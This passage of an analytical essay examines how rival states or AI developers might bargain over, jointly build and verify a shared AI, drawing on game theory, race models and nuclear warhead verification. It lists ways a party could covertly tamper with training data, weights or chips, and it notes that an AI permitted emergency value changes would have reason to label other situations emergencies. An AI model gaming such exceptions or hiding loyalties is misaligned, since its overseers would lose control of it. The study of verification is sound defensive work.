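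The conditions are also demanding. The proof assumes that the parties commit independently, although the Center reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument may hold without this assumption. Each party must be able to verify what the other would have done in circumstances that never arose. It must also expect that a rival who declines the arrangement won't punish it for offering it. The Center acknowledges that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a better fallback unconditionally, which a rival could exploit.

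Developers could rule out these methods by accident. A seemingly prudent rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval would stop it from adopting a surrogate goal when it couldn't reach anyone in time. The Center suggests a narrow exception for such cases. The exception would need careful wording, because an AI allowed to change its values in an emergency would have a reason to classify other situations as emergencies. The Center also says, based on what it describes as anecdotal evidence, that today's models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements.

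### A long deal is worth holding out for

Delay can also stop the parties from reaching a good deal. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon treated cooperation between states as two stages, in which they first bargain over a deal and then have to keep to it. Political scientists had often argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats has more to lose. Fearon pointed out that a long future also makes the terms matter more, which gives each state more reason to hold out for better ones.

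A shared AI might run for decades. Suppose the robot will divide one cake a week for twenty years, and A and B each get their fallback every week until they sign. A wants the equal-gains outcome, worth 21.7 to her and 16.7 to B. B wants Nash's, worth 20 to each. A loses 10 points for each week she holds out instead of giving in, and if she wins, she gains 1.7 points every week afterwards. If the robot lasted only ten weeks, waiting another week would be worthwhile only if B was at least two-thirds likely to give in that week, but over twenty years a chance of 0.6 per cent is enough.

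B's calculation is similar. In the equilibrium in which both hold out, each gives in just often enough to keep the other undecided between holding out and giving in, and the stalemate lasts 99 weeks on average. The delay cancels out the expected gain from winning, so over the twenty years A can expect an average of 20 points a week and B 16.7, which is what each would have got by conceding on the first day. The model also has equilibria in which one side gives in immediately, but it doesn't determine which side.

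A machine that enforces its own terms could be harder to agree on than an ordinary treaty. Governments often sign vague or imperfect treaties because they expect to reinterpret them or leave. If they believed that a shared AI would faithfully follow its priority weights for fifty years, they would have reason to fight over even small differences in those weights.

A shorter deal would lower the stakes, but it would also give the parties more occasions to hold out. In its earlier paper on coordination between developers, the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that a party may accept a failure in one round if it expects this to win better terms in later ones. The paper compares these rounds to a developer's successive AI releases. As a compromise, the parties could use a random draw at the start to choose between A's preferred terms and B's, then keep those terms for a long time, so that neither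 could gain by waiting. They would still have to agree on the odds of the draw.

### Racing as the fallback

The calculation above assumes that nothing changes while the parties wait. Rival AI developers would probably keep racing to build their own systems during the talks, and each one's fallback if the talks fail is the likely result of that race.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest team builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI avoids disaster equals the winner's safety level. A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's score ranges from 1 when there is no enmity between the teams to 0 when there is full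 enmity.

Suppose two teams, A and B, know each other's capability and A leads by 0.4. Under full enmity, where neither team places any value on the other's success, the highest safety level A can choose without being overtaken is 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If A were more careful, B would abandon nearly all its precautions to overtake it, because B prefers a small chance of a safe victory to none. If each team valued the other's safe success half as much as its own, A could raise its safety level to 0.8. B could still overtake A with a safety level just under 0.4, but the resulting chance of safe success, just under 40 per cent, would be worth no more to B than A's 80 per cent chance.

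Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and greater enmity can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that information can also increase the danger. The table gives the probability of disaster for two fully hostile teams whose capabilities are equally likely to take any value from 0 to a maximum of either 2 or 1.

| What each team knows | Maximum capability of 2 | Maximum capability of 1 |
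|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, even its own | 0 | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know its own position has to choose one level of safety for every situation. Cutting safety a little would change the result only if the race happened to be close, so the team has little reason to do so. A team that knows it is weak, or only just ahead, has a much stronger reason to take risks. In the right-hand column, where capability matters less, the race is more dangerous overall, but learning about the rival adds no danger once each team knows its own position.

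This creates a problem for negotiators, who need evidence of each other's progress to judge how each would fare without a deal. If they exchange it and the talks then fail, they may race more recklessly than before. The model contains no agreements, so the finding isn't an argument against inspections under a signed one. The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down, and that each team chooses once, with no chance to react. The percentages follow from these assumptions and don't estimate the risk from any real race.

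The model can still show when a leader would want a deal. Suppose a safe victory is worth a whole cake, or 30 points. With a lead of 0.4 and full enmity, A can expect 0.4 × 30 = 12 from the race, so an even split worth 20 is much better for her. With a lead of 0.7 she can expect 21, so she would refuse an even split but should still accept a deal that gave her 24 and B 12. With a lead of 1 or more she can win with full precautions, so B has nothing to offer her.

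### The leader's refusal

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ruled out any joint venture with China to develop AI. He said the US was "leading by a lot" and wanted to stay ahead, the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reported. He also said that in a joint project the Chinese would "immediately gain access to things that we know that they don't know".

The two governments had been moving closer on narrower questions. After a May summit in Beijing, China confirmed that they would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*). They held the first one in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After President Xi visited Washington that month, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with another meeting by November, and a channel for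 communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

Experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, expected the talks to produce a system for reporting incidents, not cooperation on technology. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. An AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would probably qualify.

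Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account reports no comment on AI from Trump and does not mention military AI or joint development.

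American officials described a broader understanding. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. He added that competition for AI supremacy would not affect this agreement (Reuters in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks included the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how it would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

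Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what they would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). By late November, the two countries had a dialogue, an incident channel and an unwritten understanding about military decisions. They had published no inspection arrangements, and there was no sign that Trump had changed his mind about building anything with China.

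The September and November agreements require little of the leader. The incident channel and the rule about human involvement do not require either side to share its technology, and they barely change either side's prospects in the race. A shared AI would change those prospects, so these agreements are weak evidence that the two governments are moving towards one. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

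Of Trump's two reasons, the one about secrets is harder to answer. If the US shared its methods and the project then collapsed, it would face a stronger rival, because China would keep what it had learned. In the 2016 model, a smaller lead also forces the leader to take more risks. A joint project that failed halfway could therefore leave both countries in more danger than if they had never started. This is one way the parties' fallbacks can change during construction.

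The argument from being ahead depends on how large the lead is and how dangerous the race is. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the US has an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. In the model, a lead that the rival thinks it can close makes the race dangerous and a poor fallback if bargaining fails. Trump, however, has called concerns about AI safety a "hoax", MyJoyOnline reported. A leader who thinks the race carries little risk will value winning it highly, and may reasonably refuse terms that a more worried leader with the same lead would accept.

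The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that coordination is most likely when one developer is clearly ahead, because the others can see what it has chosen and adapt. In a close race, each developer may commit to a choice before seeing the other's. But a clear leader may choose to build alone, and the others can't create a joint project just by adapting to that choice.

Trump's refusal is also much weaker than the commitments in DiGiovanni's model. Nothing binds him or his successors to it, and he announced the joint guardrails after months of insisting that regulation would help China win. American policy could change again if Chinese developers caught up, or if engineers found a way for the US to contribute to a shared AI without revealing how its own models work.

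## Handing resources to the shared AI

Signing an agreement doesn't stop the parties from breaking it. Suppose A and B each own a robot and sign a treaty to split the cake evenly, and an even split is worth 20 to each. If one robot cheats, its owner gets 25 and the other party gets 2. If both cheat, A gets 10 and B gets 5, the same as without a treaty. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat if no court can punish them.

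They could instead give both robots to a single machine that carries out the agreed split. Once the transfer is complete, neither party would have a robot left to cheat with, whereas a treaty can only give them reasons to comply.

### Joint construction

In 2008, Dai suggested that two AIs might merge into a new machine that would combine their utility functions by a fixed method. By 2009, Dai preferred to let the AIs bargain over the machine's design, because a fixed method might give one of them too little reason to join. The revised proposal has four steps.

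1. The two AIs bargain until they agree on a decision procedure.
2. They build a new AI that follows this procedure, and each monitors the construction.
3. Each transfers all its resources to the new AI.
4. Both original AIs shut down.

Tim Freeman had earlier proposed that an AI could prove what program it runs by rebuilding itself from scratch while another AI watched. Dai's version needs the same technology, and Dai acknowledged assuming that it exists.

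One reply formalized the idea as a game. Each party submits a joint plan, which states what both of them will do, and a fallback strategy. If the joint plans match, the parties carry them out. Otherwise, each follows its own fallback. In the treaty example, both could submit "split the cake" as the joint plan and "cheat" as the fallback. B gains nothing by submitting a different joint plan, because A would then cheat and B would get at most 5.

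The participants worked out that this game can sustain any deal that gives each party at least its security level, meaning the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Here that is 10 for A and 5 for B, so the game can enforce any deal that both would want to sign, but it doesn't determine which one they reach. The equal-gains outcome requires the parties to roll a die, so the participants extended the game to allow joint plans with a shared random draw.

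Dai then added a step after the parties build the machine, in which each decides whether to transfer its resources to it. This doesn't change the result, provided the parties program the machine to use their fallback strategies if either keeps its resources.

### Programs that read each other

Joint construction is closely related to work in game theory. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered players who submit computer programs to act for them. He used an idea from the early days of computing, that a program is both a set of instructions and a text that other programs can read. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and otherwise cheats.

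If A and B both submit this program, they cooperate and get 20 each. If B submits anything else, A's program cheats and B gets at most 5. Neither can gain by changing its program, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once. Without such programs, players usually need a long series of games to sustain cooperation, so that they can punish cheating later.

Tennenholtz proved a general version for any number of players. Everyone submits the same program, which contains the agreed plan and a punishment for each player. If one player's program differs, the others all switch to strategies that keep that player's payoff as low as they can. This result is a folk theorem, and DiGiovanni and Clifton later proved a similar one for parties with private information. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) trace the basic idea to a 1988 paper by Howard.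 *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out that legal contracts work in a similar way, because each side commits to honour the contract if the other does.

Dai conjectured that AIs could reach the same deals by reading one another's programs as by merging. AIs that could read each other's code would probably all adopt one decision procedure, and so act as a single machine. The forum discussion supported the conjecture for two players, provided that shared random draws were allowed both when merging and when reading programs. A merged machine could roll a die itself, while separate programs can produce a random draw if each party secretly submits a number from 0 to 5 along with its program. The programs add the two numbers and give A the whole cake if the total is divisible by 6. If either party picks its number at random, the result is random, whatever the other picks. The numbers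 must be secret because if B saw A's number first, B could choose one that stopped A from winning.

Tennenholtz assumes that players will make the moves his computer works out for them. Rival states couldn't assume that, because B could submit an honest program, learn that A's would cooperate, and then order its army to do something else. Joint construction deals with this by giving the machine control of the army.

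Comparing programs letter by letter also makes cooperation fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle. An extra blank line in B's program would make A's program cheat. They instead study programs that simulate each other, so that two programs that act alike get the same treatment. Parties that build one machine avoid this problem because they agree on a single text before they start.

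### Objections to the transfer

In a later discussion, a critic argued that an AI could fake any source code it showed to a rival, and that more advanced AIs would be better at this. The critic concluded that sufficiently advanced agents would always suspect each other and end up at war. Joint construction answers part of this objection, because A's old program will control nothing after the transfer and B needs to trust only the machine they built together. But A might hide something in the machine's parts, or secretly keep a tenth of her chips, which could still run her old program.

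Timing gives the parties another chance to cheat. If A and B agree to hand over everything and shut down at the same moment, either could gain by waiting to see whether the other goes through with it. One commenter compared this to two people on the telephone who agree to hang up on the count of three.

Dai's answer was to ensure that neither party loses anything by transferring its resources first. If only one party transfers, the machine acts exactly as that party would have acted alone. It follows the joint plan only when both have transferred. This works only if the machine can detect whether a transfer is complete, and if the parties could still do as well alone as they could before they built it.

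Others suggested transferring resources in small, visible instalments. If A and B take turns handing over a tenth of their resources, the party that goes first risks only a tenth at a time. A participant objected that this party could still lose an instalment, and that a method that made each instalment safe would also make a single transfer safe. Some assets can't be divided, such as a legal privilege or an obligation to a third party. Instalments also differ in value, and the one that contains a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, may be worth more than all the others together.

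*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* suggests that AIs will coordinate far more easily than humans do, for example by merging into unified agents. One reply was that this ability will probably grow gradually, and that current AIs can't merge. Safety rules might also prevent a merger. If A's AI and its successors must take orders only from A's engineers, and B's AI and its successors only from B's engineers, no single successor could obey both rules.

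Governments can't shut themselves down as Dai's AIs would. Even if a state handed over its chips, weights and electricity contracts, its engineers would keep what they know. The most a state could do is transfer so much that rebuilding on its own would take too long to be worthwhile.

### How construction changes the bargain

Even if the finished AI can enforce the deal, the parties must first build it, perhaps over several years, and they will learn from each other as they do. Political scientists have studied the resulting problem as a cause of war.

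Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that rational states may reject a deal that would benefit both if they expect the balance of power to shift. In his model, the states have no secrets and understand each other's motives perfectly. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack later.

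Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple version of the condition. Two patient states divide a territory in every period, and a war would permanently destroy a fraction d of its value. If the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ, the declining state will fight now when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

Suppose d is 0.2 and the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 0.3 to 0.6. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the territory's value. If it waits, its rival can insist on 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which leaves 0.52, so it fights. Both would prefer a permanent split of 0.6 for the declining state and 0.4 for the rising one, but the rising state can't commit to keeping that split. If its chance of winning were going to rise only to 0.5, the declining state could keep 0.6 by waiting, and there would be no war. More generally,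 Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than the total gain from agreeing.

The same problem can stop a joint project even when no war is involved. Suppose A has a clear lead and could get 18 alone, while B could get only 5. The equal-gains rule gives A 24.3 and B 11.3. But to build the machine, they must pool their know-how, and B could then build a good robot of its own. A's fallback would fall to 6, because B would be a much stronger rival, and B's would rise to 14. If B then reopened the negotiations, the rule would give A less than the 18 it could have had alone.

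| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback at the start | 18 | 5 |
| Promised split | 24.3 | 11.3 |
| Fallback after pooling know-how | 6 | 14 |
| Reopened split | 14.7 | 22.7 |

A foresees this and refuses to start, so A gets 18 and B gets 5, although each would have gained 6.3 if B had kept its promise. B may be sincere, but A knows that B will later have a reason to break the promise. President Trump expressed a similar worry when he complained that a joint project would give China access to American secrets.

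Whether A refuses depends on both the bargaining rule and the size of the shift. Under Nash's rule, the reopened split would be 19 for A and 20.5 for B, so A would go ahead but gain little.

A leader that refuses to share may still face a commitment problem, because its rival is now the one in decline. The leader could promise to share the benefits later, but its rival could not enforce that promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that such problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). A credible shared AI would reduce this danger, which gives the leader a reason to look for terms it can accept.

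### Hold-up

A can lose bargaining power even if B learns nothing from her. Economists use the term *hold-up* for cases in which one party makes an investment that is useful only within a partnership, and the other party then takes advantage of this to demand better terms.

Suppose the fallbacks are 10 and 5 again, but A must first build a data centre that suits only the joint machine and costs her the equivalent of 12 points. If the bargain took this cost into account, equal gains would give A 25.7 before subtracting the cost and B 8.7, so each would end up 3.7 better off than without a deal. But once A has spent the money, she can't recover it whether or not the deal goes ahead, so it no longer affects the bargain, and B can insist on the usual split of 21.7 for A and 16.7 for B. That would leave A with 9.7 after the cost, less than the 10 she would get by staying out, so she doesn't build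 the data centre.

If each party pays half the cost as construction proceeds, A ends up with 15.7 and B with 10.7, even on the reopened terms. A's know-how is harder to protect this way, because she can't take it back and B bears no equal loss.

### Paying at each stage

Dividing the work into stages fails as a remedy if A gets nothing until the end. Suppose she hands over her know-how in ten equal parts, each of which lowers her fallback by 1.2 and raises B's by 0.9, and the robot works only when it has all ten. After three parts, A could get 14.4 by leaving. Finishing the project on B's terms would give her 14.7, so she would stay, and B would know it. A can foresee that she would end up with less than the 18 she could get by leaving at the start, so she never hands over the first part.

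Handing over resources in stages works better if the machine is useful from the start. Suppose it divides one cake a week for a hundred weeks and needs another hundredth of A's know-how each week. Even if B renegotiates every week, A's share falls only gradually, from about 24.3 to 14.7. Her average is 20.3, more than the 18 she would get alone.

But the transfer has to be slow. If the robot keeps working after A has handed over everything, she gets only 14.7 a week from then on. For A to benefit from the deal, the transfer must last about three-fifths of the robot's working life, or twelve years for a robot that lasts twenty. Few AI systems are likely to stay useful that long.

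Powell describes a related result of Fearon's from 1996. If each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the states never fight, and the rising state makes a series of demands that the other is just willing to accept. A sudden jump in power can still cause a war, such as when a state gains control of a mountain pass. In Powell's version, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to cause a war, where d is the share of the territory's value that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the value, the jump must be at least 0.25. An AI project may contain such a jump, since a party that copies a model's weights gets the results of all the model's training at once.

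### Deposits

B could make its promise more credible by leaving a deposit with a third party, who would give it to A if B walked out. If the deposit is worth the same number of points to both, each point lowers B's fallback by one and raises A's by one. A deposit of 2.5 changes the fallbacks after pooling from (6, 14) to (8.5, 11.5). The reopened split would give A exactly 18, so A would join if the deposit were any larger.

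A deposit of 10.5 would restore the original terms. Under equal gains, the parties' payoffs always differ by the same amount as their fallbacks. A's fallback was 13 points higher than B's when they signed, and this deposit would make it 13 points higher again, at 16.5 for A and 3.5 for B. A would have no reason to provoke a breakdown to collect the deposit, because the deal is worth 24.3 to her.

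If the deposit works, nobody collects it. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, describe a similar effect when parties choose AI agents to negotiate for them. In one example, the agents can communicate only if both parties choose the same message format, but each party prefers a different one. A mediator recommends one format and promises to reward a party that chooses it if the other doesn't. Each party then does best to follow the recommendation whatever the other does, so both choose the same format and the mediator pays nothing.

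In other cases the mediator does have to pay. Madmon and Tennenholtz used results from bargaining games between language models to calculate the effect of vouchers that parties would receive only if both used the recommended models. The vouchers raised the combined payoff by about 30 per cent and cost about 10 per cent of the original payoff.

Such schemes need an authority that can enforce payments, as Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge, and two great powers may not trust anyone to hold the money. The two powers might first build a simple machine that only holds the deposits and releases them under agreed conditions. It would need no secret know-how, so building it should barely change how either side would fare without a deal. Nobody has shown that this would work between states, and the machine would still need a reliable way to identify who broke the agreement.

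### Split custody

The parties could also divide control of the chips and weights so that neither could use them alone. For example, they could encrypt the weights and each keep half of the key. Suppose this keeps B's fallback at 5, while A's still falls to 6 because her chips are tied up in the project. The reopened split gives A 20.3 and B 19.3. A would still join, though she would prefer the terms she was first promised. If B also tied up assets and its fallback fell by the same 12 points as A's, the original split would survive, because under equal gains the split doesn't change when both fallbacks fall by the same amount.

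Splitting the key doesn't erase what engineers remember, and it protects the chips only if neither party can seize them. Fearon compares states that gain an advantage by striking first to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a fair fight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A would gain control of the shared site with probability 0.8 if A raided it first and 0.4 if B did, and a raid would cost each side 0.15 of the site's value. A would need a share of at least 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65 to refrain from attacking, and B would need at least 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45. These shares add up to 1.1, which is more than the whole site, so no division would satisfy both.

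The prospect of future dealings wouldn't deter the parties from raiding each other if the victim couldn't recover enough to retaliate. Fearon thought that first-strike advantages usually narrow the range of possible deals without eliminating it. The parties could widen that range by placing the chips where a raid would be slow and expensive, or by dividing them between sites so that capturing one site would be of little use.

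### Limits on what each side learns

The parties can also reduce the shift in power itself, for example by keeping their engineers in separate teams and exchanging sealed components instead of designs. If this halved the shift, the fallbacks after pooling would be 12 for A and 9.5 for B, and the reopened split would give A 20.8 and B 18.3. A would then join even if she were certain that B would reopen the terms. In this example, she would join as long as the shift was less than about three-quarters of its full size, so the parties wouldn't need perfect secrecy.

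B would learn less under these limits, but it should accept them if A would otherwise refuse and leave it with 5. Limits can still hurt one side more than the other. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, a platform bans a tool that gives one bargainer information about market prices. The combined payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the payoff of the party that loses the tool falls from 3.90 to 3.85, so that party might ask for compensation.

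Secrecy also makes it harder for B to check A's work. A sealed component protects A's methods but could contain a hidden loyalty to A. B will therefore want to inspect the component before handing over its own resources, and A will agree only if the inspection doesn't show B how to copy it.

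## Checking the building process without exposing secrets

The conflict over inspecting A's sealed component comes up at every step from the signed specification to the running machine. The closest precedent is nuclear arms control, where researchers have worked since the 1990s on ways for rivals to inspect each other's warheads without learning how they are built.

### From the specification to the running machine

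Suppose A's engineers build the household robot in A's laboratory. They turn the specification into training examples, write a program that uses the examples to adjust the model's weights, and run the program on thousands of chips. Then they save the finished weights to a file and copy it onto the robot. If A substitutes something at any step, B can no longer learn much about the robot from its checks on the earlier steps.

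| Link | What B must establish | How A could make a substitution unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The engineers worked from the text that both parties signed | They use a later draft, or read a vague clause in A's favour |
| Data | The model learned from the approved examples and no others | A adds, drops or rewords a few examples among millions |
| Training code | The program that ran is the one both parties reviewed | A changes one setting, or a piece of outside software that the program uses |
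| Hardware | The chips did the calculations that the program required | A's chips alter some results or keep false records |
| Final weights | The file came out of this training run | A trains another model in private and hands over that file |
| Running copy | The robot uses this file and takes no hidden instructions | A swaps the file after the inspection |

A hash helps with several of these links. It is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. If A and B both sign the hash of the training data before work begins, A can't later pass off other data as the agreed set. B can keep the hash without seeing the data.

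But a matching hash doesn't show that the engineers used the data, or that the data is fair to B. B also has to trust the computer that calculates the hash. If the computer belongs to A, it could display the right string whatever file it holds. B therefore needs a measuring device on A's premises that it can trust, and A needs to know that the device won't reveal anything to B beyond the hash.

### Two demands on one device

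The treaties between the United States and Russia limit deployed strategic weapons, and inspectors can check compliance by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers. A future treaty might also cover warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement. Inspectors would then have to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead, but the radiation measurements they would use could reveal the warhead's design.

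*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes two demands on a device that measures warheads. The host, who owns the warhead, must confirm that the device leaks no secrets, which is called certification. The inspector must confirm that its results are accurate, which is called authentication. Either is fairly easy alone, but they conflict because each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private. A host who had it last could rig it to approve a fake warhead, and an inspector who had it last could hide a recorder in it.

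The usual proposal is an information barrier, a set of hardware, software and procedures that surrounds the measurement and releases only an agreed result. A device might measure the plutonium in a container, compare the amount with a threshold and show a green or red light. This protects the host's secrets but also hides nearly everything the inspector could use to tell whether the light shows the true result.

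A host who knows the threshold also knows how to cheat. If the light turns green at two kilograms of plutonium, the host can remove everything above two kilograms and still pass. The alternative is to compare each warhead with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that the inspector already accepts as real. This test is harder to fool, but the inspector must first find a real warhead to measure.

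### Taking some of the devices apart

MacArthur and colleagues propose to satisfy both sides by building several identical devices. The two sides design the device together, and neither may include a part that the other doesn't fully understand. The host then certifies every copy. The inspector picks one at random for the inspection and one or more others to take home and dismantle. The inspector never opens the device that measures the warhead, and the host can't know in advance which device that will be.

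Suppose the host has altered one of n devices, and the inspector picks k of them at random to take apart. The chance of catching the altered one is k/n. With ten devices, dismantling three gives a 30 per cent chance and dismantling nine gives 90 per cent.

The host succeeds only if the altered device escapes dismantling and the inspector picks it for the measurement. With one altered device in ten, the host has a 10 per cent chance, however many of the others the inspector dismantles. Dismantling more devices helps mainly against a host who alters several. If the inspector dismantles only one, the host does best to alter five, and succeeds 28 per cent of the time. If the inspector dismantles three, the host does best to alter two, and succeeds 13 per cent of the time.

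The same arithmetic applies to the chips in a data centre. If A has altered only one chip out of 10,000 and B dismantles 100 at random, B has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. If A has to alter 500 chips for its plan to work, B has a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. Random checks are therefore likely to miss a small, well-placed change, even when they would reliably catch large-scale fraud.

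They also assume that nobody touches the devices between the choice and the measurement, so both sides must guard the devices throughout. MacArthur and colleagues warn that this can be cumbersome and expensive. Testing the chosen device on site is also difficult, because the host would own the plutonium samples and would probably know which one was inside.

### What Britain and Norway learned

Britain and Norway began testing these ideas together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping it acquire any, so both had a legal reason to keep warhead secrets out of the work. Their paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), describes what they found.

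In an exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in 2010, British staff played the host and Norwegians played the inspectors. The host, instructed to put security first, withheld the building's plans and would not say how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors couldn't judge whether their seals would work, whether someone could remove material by another route, or whether the host could fool the radiation detector. Fire and explosives rules also cut into their time. They left without a clear idea of how the building fitted into the dismantlement process.

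The two countries also built an information barrier that checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. The engineers used ordinary commercial components and wrote the software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in a form close to machine code, to learn which version would be easier to authenticate. They tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved it, and tested it again in 2014. After eight years the device worked in a laboratory, but its makers still called it a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

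That record is discouraging for anyone hoping to verify a large AI project quickly. The barrier runs on a battery and gives a single yes-or-no result, while an AI data centre contains thousands of complex chips and a lot of software. But inspectors of an AI project would mostly compare digital files, which either match or don't, whereas warhead measurements always contain some random noise.

Norway and the United Kingdom showed that foreign inspectors can enter sensitive sites without compromising national security. They concluded that the parties should agree on detailed procedures beforehand, because a host surprised by a request will restrict everything. They also distinguished trust in the other side's intentions from confidence in one's own ability to detect a change in its behaviour. Inspectors who get on well with their hosts may mistake trust for confidence. Rival states building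 an AI would start with little trust, so they would depend on this kind of confidence.

Five years later, *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reported that no information barrier had been authenticated. In one case, the United States had certified a barrier for use on a classified object with Russian visitors present, but the visitors could not check that it worked as claimed.

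### Proving a match and nothing else

Another approach is to avoid measuring the secret at all. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed verifying nuclear warheads this way, borrowing from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They presented the proposal in 2012 as *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* and published it in *Nature* in 2014 as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*.

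An example with marbles shows how one party can prove a claim without revealing the secret behind it. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that both contain the same number of marbles, without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts those. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't tell what that number was because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

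If one bag held ten fewer marbles, Alice could cheat by putting ten extra in one bucket of one pair. She succeeds only if Bob doesn't count that pair, which happens one time in ten. The k/n rule applies again, with k = 9 and n = 10. If Bob demands a second round with fresh buckets, her chance of success falls to one in a hundred.

For warheads, neutrons take the place of the marbles. The inspector shines a beam of them through the object onto a set of detectors, and the pattern that gets through would normally reveal the design. To hide it, the host loads each detector in advance with a count equal to the number of neutrons a genuine warhead would block. Suppose a detector would count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way, and a genuine warhead lets 400 through. The host loads that detector with 600, so after the measurement it shows about 1,000. Every other detector does too, as if there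 had been no warhead. If a fake lets 500 through, the detector shows about 1,100. Random variation in such a count is only about 32, so the extra 100 stands out.

The host could load 500 to make the fake pass. To prevent this, the host must prepare a loaded set for every object, including a reference warhead that the inspector believes is real, and the inspector randomly assigns the sets to the objects. With one reference and one fake, the fake gets its own set half the time and passes. Otherwise the fake shows 1,100 and the real warhead shows 900. The mismatch exposes the fraud and may reveal something about the design, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

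Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, work out the odds for more objects. With n objects including the reference, the host's best strategy is to make all the others fake. The fraud then goes unnoticed if the one genuine set happens to go to the reference, which has a probability of 1/n. Even when the sets don't match the objects, the test may miss it with some probability β. The total chance of escape is at most

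1/n + (1 − 1/n) × β

For ten objects and a β of 0.1, this is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A second independent round would reduce it to less than 4 per cent.

Philippe and colleagues tested the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a hood. They used detectors in which neutrons form visible bubbles, because electronic ones would be easier to tamper with. When the hidden pattern matched the reference, the counts were flat apart from the expected noise. Three altered patterns stood out clearly. A fourth, with one steel cube replaced by an aluminium one, gave a result that a genuine object would produce about 1.3 per cent of the time. They suggest a stricter test or more repetitions to detect a change that small. The experiment used no nuclear material, so it supports the principle but doesn't show that the method would work on a warhead.

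The method also needs the reference warhead. The inspector might choose one from a missile on active duty, on the assumption that a state wouldn't arm its missiles with fakes. Rivals building a shared AI have no equivalent, because nobody has yet built a model that both accept as fair. They could use a comparison to check that the robot runs the weights they inspected earlier, but not that those weights were good.

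Glaser and colleagues' 2020 paper contains a simpler idea that AI developers could use directly. The host stores a template of twelve numbers on a punched card and publishes the card's hash. The inspector checks the card once against a trusted warhead, and at every later visit checks only that the hash has not changed. This commits the host to numbers that the inspector has never seen. If the host later wants to reveal some of them, it can cover the card with a mask with holes over those numbers.

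### Training records that B can partly rerun

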